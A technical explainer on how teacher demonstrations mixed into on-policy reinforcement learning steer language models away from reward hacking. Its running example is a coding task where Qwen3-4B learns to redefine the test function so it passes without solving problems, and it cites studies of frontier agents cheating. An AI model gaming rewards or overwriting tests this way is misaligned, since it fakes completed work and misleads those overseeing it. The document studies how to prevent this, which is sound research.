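# Mixing teacher demonstrations into on-policy reinforcement learning to steer which strategies a model acquires

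## On-policy reinforcement learning, teacher demonstrations and exploits

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after a model has learned to predict text, often on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming problems with tests. The model being trained is called the *policy*, or the *student* when there is also a teacher. Formally, the policy is a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y given a prompt x. A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from that distribution.

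In each step of on-policy RL, the student samples several rollouts for each prompt, a reward function scores them, and a parameter update makes the high-scoring rollouts more likely and the others less likely. The updated student then produces the next batch. *On-policy* data come from the current student, or in practice from a version a few updates old. Data from any other source are *off-policy*. According to *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), RL with checkable rewards differs from imitation training in that the model itself generates all the training data, both correct and incorrect.

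Developers can open this closed loop by adding *teacher demonstrations*, which are solutions that a person or another model wrote. They often do this to raise scores. It is harder to establish whether the demonstrations also change the kind of solution that a student settles on, and whether they can keep it from cheating.

### A coding task with two solutions

*Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a coding environment with a deliberate loophole. The student, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, writes Python code to solve programming problems of medium or hard difficulty. The environment grades the code by calling `run_tests()`, a function that contains the test cases. If the student's code includes its own definition of `run_tests()`, that definition replaces the environment's, so the student can always pass by defining a version that checks nothing.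 A short suffix to the prompt names the function but doesn't hint that the student can redefine it.

A *strategy* is a class of attempts that get reward in the same way. This task has at least two strategies, solving the problem and overwriting the tests. Overwriting the tests is an *exploit*, or *reward hack*, because it earns the training reward without doing the intended task. The training reward is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what the developers want. The *true reward* measures whether the student did the intended task, and is calculated here by running the original tests in full.

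Before training, Qwen3-4B overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. It learned to exploit the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of the 200-step runs, about 79% of its responses to evaluation problems passed only tests the model had written itself, and another 14% solved the problem correctly but overwrote the tests anyway. The rate of overwriting stayed near zero in models trained on the same problems without the loophole. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* pairs a test-overwriting environment for the same model with a medical conversation task that partly rewards sycophancy, so the phenomenon does not depend on code.

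Cheating is not limited to small models either. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The two highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents running on frontier models in a setting closer to the coding task. The agents were told that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, and 33% of them cheated in the first round.

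Greater capability does not explain the spread. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes cybersecurity tests in which every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability rose. The institute concludes that the details of training substantially shape the behaviour. Training data could therefore matter, but none of these measurements isolates the effect of demonstrations.

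### How a score becomes an update

A raw reward says little without something to compare it with. The *advantage* of an attempt is how much better it scored than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the magnitude sets how hard the update pushes. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gets its baseline from the student's other attempts at the same prompt. For G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of rollout i as

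$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than older methods, since the advantage depends entirely on how a completion compares with its peers.

Suppose the student makes sixteen attempts at one hard problem from the coding task, earning 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If only one attempt passes, and it does so by overwriting the tests, its advantage is about +3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26, so the update strongly reinforces the hack. If eight attempts solve the problem honestly, one overwrites the tests and seven fail, all nine passing attempts receive the same advantage, about +0.88, because the formula doesn't distinguish the hack from the honest solutions. If all sixteen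 attempts pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the prompt.

The full GRPO objective, which training tries to maximise, has two more parts:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(w_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

The *importance weight* w is the student's probability of an output divided by the output's probability under the model that produced it. In ordinary GRPO, that model is a slightly older copy of the student. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the weight corrects for the difference between the two copies, so that the update approximates one based on fresh rollouts. Clipping removes the incentive to move an output's probability much further than a factor of 1 ± ε in the direction of its advantage. When a teacher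 wrote the output, the denominator should be the teacher's probability, and the weight can then be very far from 1.

The last term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own outputs. It grows as the policy puts more probability on outputs that are unlikely under a fixed reference model, usually the model before RL. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

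### Strategies that the student never samples

Written out in full, the gradient of expected reward is a sum over all possible outputs, and each output enters in proportion to its current probability:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Computing that sum is infeasible for a language model, so training estimates it from sampled rollouts. An output missing from those rollouts contributes nothing to the estimate, however high its reward would have been. Its probability may still change, because all outputs share the same parameters, but no reward for the strategy itself raises it.

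Whether an unlikely output ever appears depends on how many samples are drawn. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a language model gives every permitted output some positive probability, but many correct outputs are so improbable that finite sampling will not produce them. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, then n independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The same formula applies to exploits. At the initial rate of 0.09%, a group of sixteen attempts at the coding task includes an attempted hack only 1.4% of the time. But the runs used batches of 256, and if that number counts rollouts, about 18 such attempts would have occurred by step 80 even at an unchanged rate, which was evidently enough for the model to learn the exploit. On the same assumption, an exploit with an initial rate of one in ten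 million would have had about a 0.5% chance of appearing at all in the full 200 steps.

In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes building about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trying to get Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to find the exploits through RL. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks. A loophole in the reward therefore does not guarantee that a student will learn to exploit it within a feasible run, and much depends on how often that student stumbles on it.

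Among strategies that do appear, the common ones gain a growing advantage over the rare ones. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that when a model can give two correct responses, on-policy updates favour the one that was more likely at the start. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) describes how valid but rarely visited paths become progressively less likely relative to common ones.

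Wu and colleagues measured the result on 3,404 questions, mostly with a thousand or more attempts per question. After a long GRPO run, the model ProRL-1.5B-v2 had gained 48 questions that its starting model never solved and lost 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Reliability still rose. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting model, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. The 48 gains show that RL can sometimes make very rare solutions common enough to find. These counts are only indirect evidence about strategies, because a model can lose one of two ways of solving a question and still solve it.

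### Three ways to use demonstrations

The oldest remedy for a strategy that the student never tries is to show it. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given demonstrations token by token, by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_t is the next token of the demonstration and y_{<t} the tokens before it. No reward enters this formula. The student copies what the teacher wrote, mistakes and habits included, and the demonstrated strategy gains probability even if the student would never have found it.

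The effect on coverage can be large. Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same mathematics dataset, once with SFT and once with DAPO, a relative of GRPO. On the Minerva benchmark DAPO led with a single attempt per question, 40.8% to 36.0%, but with 256 attempts SFT led, 66.9% to 55.2%. SFT can install exploits too. After EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of problems with 13 other kinds of exploit, without any request to hack. Qwen 3 32B stayed below 5%. (These were not the models from the group's RL runs, so the comparison between SFT and RL is loose.)

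**Imitation before RL.** In *SFT-then-RL*, the student first imitates demonstrations, then goes through RL on its own rollouts alone. The demonstrations can make honest solutions common and exploits rare when RL begins, and this head start may decide the outcome because of the compounding just described. But if the student finds an exploit at step 90 that earns reward more reliably than honest work, the batch contains no demonstrations to counter it.

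*Mixed-policy training* combines demonstrations and rollouts within one RL stage, and the *demo ratio* is the share of the training data that comes from demonstrations. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LUFFY, a method in which each group of eight contains seven rollouts and one solution by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so the demo ratio is one in eight. The demonstration is included in the advantage calculation like any other attempt. LUFFY doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so if all seven rollouts fail, the demonstration gets an advantage of 7/8 and each rollout gets −1/8. A purely on-policy group of eight failures would have produced no update. Once the student solves the problem every time, all eight advantages are zero and imitation stops.

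That self-adjustment suits mathematics, where Yan and colleagues reward a match with a known final answer and consider reward hacking largely ruled out. It works less well when the reward can be exploited. If seven rollouts overwrite the tests and score 1 each, an honest demonstration that also scores 1 has an advantage of zero. Under this design, demonstrations influence the student most while it is failing and not at all on prompts where it already hacks reliably.

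Developers can instead keep an imitation term in the objective throughout RL that applies whatever the rewards are. One version adds the SFT loss with a fixed coefficient, so training maximises J − λL_SFT. Another applies a KL penalty with a reference model already trained on the demonstrations. Either term still pulls the model towards the teacher when all rewards in a group are equal, but a large enough difference in reward can outweigh it.

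Suppose that the reference overwrites the tests in 0.09% of responses and the trained student does so in 93%, as Qwen3-4B did. The divergence between them is then at least about 6.3 in natural-log units. With β at 0.01, the penalty for this shift is at least about 0.06 of reward, while passing a problem that the student would otherwise fail earns a full point. Yan and colleagues set β to zero and observe that recent work increasingly omits the penalty.

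Much of the available evidence comes from SFT-then-RL, while steering during RL mainly concerns mixed-policy training, and results from one do not necessarily apply to the other. If a student imitates honest solutions and later drifts into an exploit, its good starting point was not enough, but honest demonstrations in every batch might still have prevented the drift. A student that stays honest after SFT may never have sampled the exploit, in which case its honesty is not evidence of how well demonstrations work against an exploit that is already earning reward. The two approaches can also overlap, since SFT-then-RL with a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model keeps an imitation term during RL even if the demonstrations are gone.

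### Steering as a change of strategy

Demonstrations steer a student if they change which rewarded strategy it acquires, whether or not its score changes. For example, two runs of the coding task might both end with 95% of responses passing. If the student passes by overwriting tests in the run without demonstrations and by solving problems in the run with them, the demonstrations steered it, although the proxy reward is identical. If demonstrations raise the pass rate from 60% to 80% but the student solves problems by the same means in both runs, they improved its skill without steering it. Distinguishing these cases requires a control run without demonstrations, using the same student, prompts and reward, and sorting the student's own rollouts by strategy.

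True reward is a useful check but an imperfect substitute for that sorting. In the test-overwriting runs, 14% of responses solved the problem and also replaced the tests, so true reward would count them as successes despite the exploit. EleutherAI had the opposite problem when it measured hacking by the gap between an exploitable checker's score and a secure checker's score. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy attempts that passed because the tests were inadequate.

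## Theory of competing strategies under a mixed gradient

A model with only three kinds of attempt is enough to work out when a demonstration changes which strategy wins. On a given prompt, the student solves the problem honestly, exploits the reward or fails. Each option has one adjustable number, its *logit* θ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_k}}$$

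A language model does not have a separate parameter for each strategy, so the results below suggest only the direction and rough size of effects.

### Why the commoner strategy pulls ahead

For a policy of this kind, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient of the mean reward J as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = p_a\,(r_a - J), \qquad J = \sum_k p_k r_k$$

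where r_a is the reward for option a and the bracket is its advantage. The gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the odds between the two strategies, so under gradient ascent the odds change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = p_a(r_a-J) - p_b(r_b-J)$$

If both strategies earn a reward of 1, the right-hand side becomes (p_a − p_b)(1 − J). The more common strategy therefore gains on the rarer one even though they earn the same reward.

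Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same equation and conclude that training on expected reward must end with a single outcome, even with perfect exploration. They also say the odds grow exponentially, which overstates the speed because 1 − J shrinks as the student improves. In the three-option model, 1 − J is the failure rate, and once failures are nearly gone, the odds grow only as the square root of training time.

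Most of the separation happens before that. Suppose the student starts with 2% honest solutions, 1% exploits and 97% failures. Honest solutions outnumber exploits 6 to 1 when half of its attempts pass, about 16 to 1 at a 90% pass rate, and 50 to 1 at 99%. These figures follow from two quantities that stay constant during training: the sum of the logits, and the difference between e^−θ for the two rewarded strategies, where θ is a strategy's logit. If the starting shares of honest solutions and exploits are swapped, exploits lead by the same ratios.

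This is why early demonstrations can determine which strategy the model acquires. At the start, a shift of a little over 0.7 in the logit gap is enough to put the honest strategy ahead of the exploit. If the exploit stays ahead until the pass rate reaches 90%, the same reversal takes a shift of about 2.8.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) also predict that under GRPO, the solution mode with the highest initial probability takes over among those the grader accepts. Their equations describe average behaviour. Small groups add noise, which they compare to genetic drift, so chance may determine which strategy takes over when the initial probabilities are nearly equal.

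Rad and colleagues also argue that random grading errors slow learning without changing its outcome, so long as the grader passes correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Their experiments on Python problems, with artificial errors added to the grading, support this. The argument doesn't cover exploits, because in their mathematical model every wrong solution has the same chance of passing, whereas a program that overwrites the tests passes every time. Such an exploit would count as a correct solution in their equations.

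Evidence from mathematics supports the simplification that strategies behave like separate logits. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) count two attempts as the same strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other and both react similarly to updates on other attempts. Among Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's correct solutions to MATH-500 problems, pairs that used the same method reinforced each other substantially more than pairs that used different methods, which had weak or negative effects on each other. The simplification may hold less well for an exploit and an honest program, which may share more of their text than two proofs do. Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and the length of attempts, GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate on one strategy with high probability.

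When strategies earn unequal rewards, their starting probabilities can strongly affect how long the best one takes to dominate. Mei and colleagues simulated three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started at 5% probability and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When those starting probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to escape it. The policy did eventually favour the best action, as their theorem guarantees when training uses exact gradients. If the exploit earns a reward of 1.0 and honest work earns 0.9, giving honest work a head start through demonstrations therefore delays the exploit without eliminating it, although the delay may outlast the training run.

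Removing the advantage that common strategies have would not help either. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that the policy settles on producing each outcome in proportion to its reward. This is useful in molecule design, where developers want many different good answers. But if an exploit earned the same reward as honest work, this method would raise even a rare exploit to half of all attempts.

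### One demonstration in a group of eight

Consider again a group like LUFFY's, with seven rollouts and one demonstration, here an honest one. If m is the mean reward of the seven rollouts and r_d the demonstration's reward, the demonstration's advantage is

$$A_d = \tfrac{7}{8}\,(r_d - m)$$

so it is positive only when the demonstration outscores the student's average. The table gives four examples. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the logit of each strategy changes in proportion to the summed advantages of its own attempts, and the last column gives those sums.

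| The seven rollouts | Reward of the demonstration | Advantage of the demonstration | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each failure | Total push: honest / exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 failures | 1 | +0.875 | – | −0.125 | +0.875 / 0 |
| 5 exploits, 2 failures | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 / +1.25 |
| 7 exploits | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 / 0 |
| 5 exploits, 2 failures | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 / +1.5 |

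When the demonstration and five exploits all earn a reward of 1, the exploits receive five sixths of the positive signal. The demonstration still raises the baseline, which lowers each exploit's advantage from about +0.29 to +0.25.

The bottom row is the most troubling because the update trains the student away from the honest solution. This can happen if the reward gives partial credit and a sound program runs out of time on some tests, while a program that overwrites the test function gets full marks. Yan and colleagues avoided the problem in mathematics by discarding every demonstration that their answer checker marked wrong. That filter works when the reward is pass or fail, but it doesn't help when an exploit scores higher than an honest solution on a graded scale.

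When every success earns 1, the demonstration is worth exactly one extra honest success. It can offset one exploit but not two, unless the student also produces honest successes itself. Averaged over many groups, the honest strategy gains on the exploit at a rate proportional to

$$(1-J)\left[(p_{\text{honest}} - p_{\text{exploit}}) + \tfrac{1}{6}\right]$$

where J is the mean reward of the student's own rollouts. Without the demonstration, the honest strategy gains only if it is the commoner of the two. With it, the honest strategy gains as long as the exploit's lead is below one sixth, or about 17 percentage points. This is the condition for a demonstration to change the winner, and it is easiest to meet early. At its initial rate of 0.09%, Qwen3-4B's test overwriting was nowhere near such a lead.

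A higher demo ratio lets the honest strategy hold its ground against an exploit with a larger lead. In a group with two demonstrations and six rollouts, the exploit's lead can reach 40 points before the honest strategy starts to lose ground. If demonstrations make up half of the group, the honest strategy does not lose ground at any lead. However, the factor 1 − J still applies. If a student exploits the reward in 99% of its attempts and fails in the rest, rewards differ within only a few groups, so the correction would be very slow at any of these ratios.

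This analysis assumes that the demonstration counts as much as a rollout, but altered importance weights can change that. It also assumes that imitating the teacher's solution makes honest solutions more likely in general. A student might copy the style of the demonstrations and still lack the skill to solve an unfamiliar problem.

### An imitation loss of fixed weight

An SFT term with weight λ has a different effect on the odds. In the three-option model, it increases the logit gap between the honest strategy and the exploit at the rate

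$$\lambda\,(1 - p_{\text{honest}} + p_{\text{exploit}})$$

This rate does not depend on reward. It peaks at about 2λ when nearly all attempts are exploits, which is also when a demonstration inside a GRPO group loses its effect. If honest work and the exploit earn equal reward, any positive λ therefore eventually brings back the honest strategy, though a small λ may take a long time.

An exploit that gets more reward than honest work can persist despite the imitation term. Suppose the student no longer fails and the exploit's reward is higher by Δ. With an imitation weight of λ, training then maximises λ ln p_honest − Δ p_honest, up to a constant, and the honest share settles at λ/Δ, or at 100% if λ is at least Δ. If Δ is 0.5, a weight of 0.05 keeps 10% of attempts honest and a weight of 0.25 keeps half honest. These weights do not carry over to a real training run, where the loss covers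 every token of a demonstration and most tokens concern how to write the solution rather than which strategy to choose.

Robotics researchers tend to see it as a defect that imitation losses ignore reward. *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance* (Dong, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) argues that these losses can speed up early learning but often harm long-term performance, because they do not directly align with maximising reward. Its method uses demonstrations only to shape the random variation in a robot's exploratory actions, and trains the policy itself on the reward. If the reward is sound, this lets the student surpass its teacher. If the reward is faulty, the demonstrations would still help the student discover the honest strategy, but nothing would stop it from switching to an exploit that earned more reward.

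### Odds under a KL penalty

Training on expected reward alone tends towards a single strategy. A KL penalty changes the objective so that several strategies can survive at the optimum. To find that optimum, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) differentiates the penalised reward with respect to each output's probability, subject to the probabilities summing to 1. The result is

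$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

so each output keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward R(y). If every honest solution earns r_honest and every exploit r_exploit, the odds of an exploit are

$$\frac{p_{\text{exploit}}}{p_{\text{honest}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{exploit})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{honest})}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{exploit}}-r_{\text{honest}}}{\beta}\right)$$

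Suppose the reference model's odds of using the exploit rather than the other strategy are 1 to 99, and β is 0.05. If both strategies earn the same reward, the odds stay at 1 to 99. If the exploit earns 0.5 more, this multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, raising them to about 222 to 1. The two strategies are equally likely when the exploit earns 0.23 more. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) gives a β of 0.001 as an example of common practice. At that value, a reward advantage of less than 0.005 is enough to make the exploit as likely as the other strategy.

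Huang and colleagues prove the general version. If the reference model gives every strategy some probability, then for any share below 100%, the highest-reward strategy has at least that share at the optimum once the ratio of reward gap to β is large enough.

Demonstrations affect this optimum only through the reference model. If developers fine-tune the student on honest solutions but keep the original model as the reference, the demonstrations change where training starts but not the optimum. In theory, using the fine-tuned model as the reference makes the demonstrations' effect last.

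But training may not reach that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. When β is small, any gain in the share of valid outputs outweighs closeness to the reference model, and the policy can collapse onto fewer and fewer valid outputs. Even strategies with equal reward may then not keep their original odds.

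A reference model can also be too confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies reference policies fitted to an expert's behaviour, which can become almost certain of their actions in situations far from the expert's demonstrations. The KL penalty then grows without limit, which makes learning slow and unstable and worsens the final result. A reference that nearly rules out an exploit may, for the same reason, nearly rule out good solutions the teacher never showed.

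### Making honest work common and making it succeed

So far the honest strategy has had a fixed reward. In practice, honest attempts sometimes fail. Demonstrations can make the student try the honest strategy more often, and can also make those attempts succeed more often.

Chen and colleagues distinguish how often a model uses a reasoning pattern from how often that pattern succeeds. They compared models before and after RL on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems. They measured each pattern's success rate by giving the models partial responses that already followed it. RL moved the models towards patterns with higher success rates, but the success rates themselves sometimes hardly changed, most clearly on the number puzzles. In their theory, SFT brings pattern frequencies close to those in the demonstrations. They regard success rates as harder to change.

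Being more common does little to protect honest work from being displaced by exploits. Suppose 70% of attempts are honest but only 30% of those pass, while the other 30% of attempts are exploits that always pass. The mean reward is 0.51, so honest attempts have an average advantage of −0.21 and exploits have +0.49. The next update therefore discourages honest work, even though it is the more common strategy.

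In the KL example, demonstrations that made the exploit ten times rarer in the reference model would reduce its final odds from 222:1 to about 22:1. If better demonstrations instead cut the exploit's reward edge to a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.05, its odds would be about 1:36. Without a KL penalty, the two changes have more similar effects. In a two-strategy version of the model, the time a rare exploit takes to take over is roughly proportional to 1/(Δp₀), where p₀ is its initial share and Δ is its average reward edge, so making it ten times rarer delays its takeover about as much as cutting its edge to a tenth.

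How much the success rate matters depends on whether the student can learn to avoid failed honest attempts. In the earlier example, the exploit's reference odds are 1 to 99 and β is 0.05. Suppose the exploit always passes and honest attempts pass half the time. If success rates are fixed, as in Chen and colleagues' theorem, the honest strategy earns 0.5 on average and the exploit again wins by 222 to 1. But the optimum over individual outputs can favour the honest solutions that pass and suppress those that fail, in which case the exploit's odds only double, to 2 to 99. The exploit may therefore have little lasting advantage on problems the student can learn to solve reliably. On problems beyond the student's ability, the exploit keeps its full advantage, even if a demonstration changes the student's approach without improving its skill.

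### What guarantees for hybrid RL assume

A separate body of theory concerns *hybrid RL*, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset as well as from its own experience. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, analyse an algorithm called Hy-Q. It estimates the future reward of each action, acts on the current estimates to collect new experience, then fits the estimates again to the fixed dataset and all the experience so far. Their main theorem compares its successive policies π_t with any comparison policy π_e. With high probability,

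$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V^{\pi_e}-V^{\pi_t}\right) = \tilde O\!\left(\max\{C,1\}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{dH^2T\log(|F|/\delta)}\right)$$

where V is a policy's expected total reward and V_max the largest possible total. H is the number of steps in an episode, d measures the complexity of the environment, |F| is the number of candidate value functions and δ the allowed probability of failure. The coefficient C measures how well the dataset covers the comparison policy. If C is finite, the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the agent eventually does about as well as any policy that the data cover.

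The proof has two cases. If the value estimates are accurate for the situations that the agent's current policy reaches, that policy is already as good as any policy the dataset covers. Otherwise, the policy reaches something unfamiliar and the agent learns from it. The dataset may therefore contain much bad behaviour as well as good. The theorem also requires that the candidate functions include the true values and remain adequate after each round of estimation.

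The theorem applies to training in which each round of fitting uses at least as many samples from the fixed dataset as from new experience. Song and colleagues warn that starting with the dataset and then switching to online learning can cause the agent to forget the dataset, which is relevant to the choice between SFT-then-RL and mixed-policy training.

Researchers disagree about how much such data help. Song and colleagues cite earlier work that found no statistical gain for problems with a small table of states and actions, while *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) argues for provable benefits in that setting. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) constructs an example in which existing data provably reduce the number of new episodes needed. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Song and colleagues' bound can become arbitrarily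 worse as data quality falls, and offers guarantees that fall back to those of ordinary online learning.

For steering, the assumption about reward matters most. Each entry in Song and colleagues' dataset records a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. The rewards come from the same function used online, and V measures performance by that function too. If the function is a faulty proxy, the theorem guarantees about as much proxy reward as the demonstrated policy receives, and an agent can reach that level either by exploiting the proxy or by doing the task as intended. R2D3, an agent whose training data included human demonstrations, exploited a bug in one of its tasks.

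Hy-Q also estimates values, so its guarantee does not apply to GRPO. Yan and colleagues prove a weaker result for their mixed groups, which is that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero if the importance weights are bounded and the objective is smooth. In the three-option model, a policy that always exploits the reward is such a point, because every advantage is zero.

Some theory allows rewards in the existing data to follow a different distribution from online rewards. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) describes one example, Cheung and Lyu's work on simple one-step choices. In that work, the online reward defines success, and the existing data may be misleading. A developer whose reward can be exploited has the opposite problem, because the demonstrations may be better evidence than the reward of what the task requires.

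## Theory of importance weights for teacher data

One demonstration in a group of eight can overcome an exploit's lead of up to 17 percentage points, but only if it counts as much as one of the student's own successes. Under an exact importance weight, it counts for far less and barely moves the student towards the teacher. Methods that do learn from a teacher all alter or bypass the weight, and how they alter it determines which parts of a demonstration the student learns.

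### Exact weights cancel the teacher's preferences

Let q(y | x) be the probability that the teacher writes output y. Multiplying and dividing each term of the policy gradient by q gives

$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side averages over the teacher's outputs but equals the on-policy gradient. If the teacher writes a solution a hundred times as often as the student, each copy gets a weight of 1/100, so the teacher's preferences cancel out of the expected update. A lasting bias towards the teacher's strategy therefore requires a weight other than π/q or a separate imitation loss.

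The cancellation holds only if the teacher sometimes writes everything that the student might write. A teacher that never overwrites the tests fails this condition, because no reweighting of honest solutions can stand in for the missing exploits. The demonstrations then supply only the honest terms of the sum, and a developer who adds them to ordinary rollouts counts those terms slightly too often. In the three-option model, the weight for a teacher that is always honest is p_honest, the student's own rate of honest solutions. With seven rollouts, one demonstration and the student's mean reward as the baseline, the honest strategy gains on an equally rewarded exploit as long as the exploit's lead is below

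$$\frac{p_{\text{honest}}}{7-p_{\text{honest}}}$$

For a student that solves the problem honestly 2% of the time, that is a lead of 0.3 percentage points. The lead disappears if the denominator of the importance weight is the mixture that produced the whole group, ⅞π + ⅛q, because the student's own rollouts cover anything the student might write.

Exact weights don't change the average update, but each training run sees only a finite sample. Suppose the honest strategy has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the run contains 1,000 groups with seven rollouts each. About half of such runs never sample the honest strategy, while the rest reinforce it at full strength at least once. Adding an exactly weighted demonstration to every group contributes a ten-thousandth of a full-strength update each time, or a tenth of one over the whole run. This makes the outcome depend a little less on luck and,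 because early leads compound, could occasionally change which strategy wins, but its steering effect is weak.

### Whole solutions and single tokens

The weight of a complete solution is a product over its tokens:

$$w(y)=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the teacher gives every token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.8, the solution's importance weight is (0.8/0.9)¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁵¹. The demonstration then has no measurable effect, even though the two models give each token similar probabilities.

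The average weight over the teacher's possible outputs is still 1 if the teacher can produce everything the student can, so a few very rare outputs must have enormous weights. Suppose each token has two options, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under the teacher and 0.8 and 0.2 under the student. The mean squared weight is then 0.8²/0.9 + 0.2²/0.1, or about 1.11 per token, which compounds to about 6 × 10⁴⁵ over 1,000 tokens. An estimate from any feasible number of demonstrations would almost always be close to zero and, very occasionally, extremely large.

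GRPO avoids the cumulative product by weighting each token with its own ratio, which is 0.89 in the first example. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *When All Rollouts Fail* that this ratio corrects for the choice of the next token given the text so far, but not for the fact that the text so far came from the other policy. Correcting for that too would require the cumulative product.

Dropping the product departs further from exact weighting than any other step in the language-model methods described below. It raises the weight of the demonstration in the first example by about 51 orders of magnitude. It also trains the student to continue from the middle of solutions that it would almost never have begun. Much of the pull towards the teacher comes from this step, before any deliberate adjustment.

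### Missing probabilities, clipping and negative advantages

Even the ratio for a single token requires the teacher's probability. The provider of a commercial model may not release it, and a solution written by a person has no teacher probability. Different tokenisers are also a problem, because if the student's splits `run_tests` into two tokens and the teacher's splits it into three, no teacher probability corresponds to a single student token. Where the probabilities could be computed, the developer still has to run the teacher over the whole dataset again.

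Clipping also works differently on teacher data. With ε at 0.2, GRPO's clipping range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio for a fresh rollout starts at 1, so clipping affects only tokens whose probability has since changed. The ratio for a teacher's token might start at 0.01. If the advantage is positive, the minimum in the GRPO objective preserves the gradient, and the student can learn the token. If the advantage is negative, the gradient is zero whenever the ratio is below 0.8.

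That asymmetry is useful because negative advantages can do damage on text the student would almost never write. Suppose the student gives a teacher's token a probability of 0.0001. Without a weight or clipping, a negative advantage pushes the token's logit down at almost full strength, although there is hardly any probability left to remove. The same update raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, which sharpens the student's existing preferences. An importance weight shrinks this update nearly to zero. Dropping both the weight and the clipping to speed up imitation is therefore risky when rewards are graded, because an honest demonstration can have a negative advantage if it scores below the exploits it is compared with.

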